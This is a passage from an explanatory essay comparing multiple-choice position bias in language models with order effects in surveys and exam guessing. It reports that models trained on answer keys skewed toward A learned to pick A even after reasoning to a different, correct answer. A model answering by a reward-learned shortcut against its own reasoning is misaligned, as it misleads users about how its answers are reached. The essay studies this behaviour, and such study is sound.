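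Correct reasoning that the model then ignores is harder to explain as satisficing. After training on questions whose correct answer was always at A, Qwen2.5-3B solved the juice-box problem and then chose a wrong option. It failed at only one of Krosnick's four steps, matching its judgment to an option, which is the easiest step in an arithmetic question.

A careless person might occasionally work out an answer and then choose a different option. Saving effort can't explain why a model would do this regularly, since it has already done the work. A habit learned in training can explain it, because choosing A earned the reward regardless of the reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore reduce a bias when the answer depends on that reasoning, but the amount of reasoning doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.

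### How stable the biases are and what can change them

Within one model, a letter preference can carry over between subjects. Zheng and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Llama model leaned toward A and B across different benchmarks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward B and C. But small changes can alter a preference. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Qwen3-8B favored the first investment on average in one set of pairs and the second in another, although both sets came from the same range of returns and risks.

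This is hard to compare directly with the stability of order effects in people, because split-ballot experiments measure an average over many people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) points out that model studies often treat a single model's probabilities as equivalent to the distribution of answers across a whole sample of people. If 60% of a sample chooses the first option, the sample contains people with different opinions, whereas a 60% probability for that option in one model only describes how that model answers.

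Some people favor early options and others favor late ones, so their biases partly cancel when their answers are combined. All copies of a model share the same bias, so adding more copies doesn't cancel it.

Survey researchers can reorder or simplify a question but can't change their respondents, whereas developers can change the model. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to match a chosen attitude to risk, and it picked the first investment 57.3% of the time. When they added penalties for treating identical investments differently and for changing a choice after a swap, this fell to 49.9%. The survey experiments have no equivalent result.

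### Why exam takers are the closer comparison

Opinion questions have no option marked as correct, so survey respondents' preference for a position doesn't come from being rewarded for matching an answer key. Satisficing theory can help explain the biases people bring to a question, but it includes nothing like a reward for answering A.

Exam takers have a reason to match the answer key. Students who guess tend to favor the positions where test writers usually place the correct answer, and a student who knows that each letter is correct about equally often can improve a guess by looking at the letters of earlier answers. Both habits are more like a model's shortcut than like a survey respondent's preference for the last option an interviewer read aloud.

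A student usually gets a score after the whole exam, while a model in training gets a reward for each response, often over thousands of questions. A sensible student who noticed that A was usually correct would choose it only when unsure, but Qwen2.5-1.5B began choosing A even on questions it could solve before.

The student can also drop the strategy when the exam ends, but training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers to every later question. The preference for A can then appear in another subject, or in the career question, where no answer earns a reward.

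In a closer human comparison, students would practice on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was more often in one position than in the others, and they would be told immediately whether each answer was right. They would then take a test in another subject with the correct answers in random positions. Comparing them with students who had practiced on questions with evenly distributed answer positions would show how much people also favor a rewarded position on new questions, and whether they ever choose it over an answer they know is correct.
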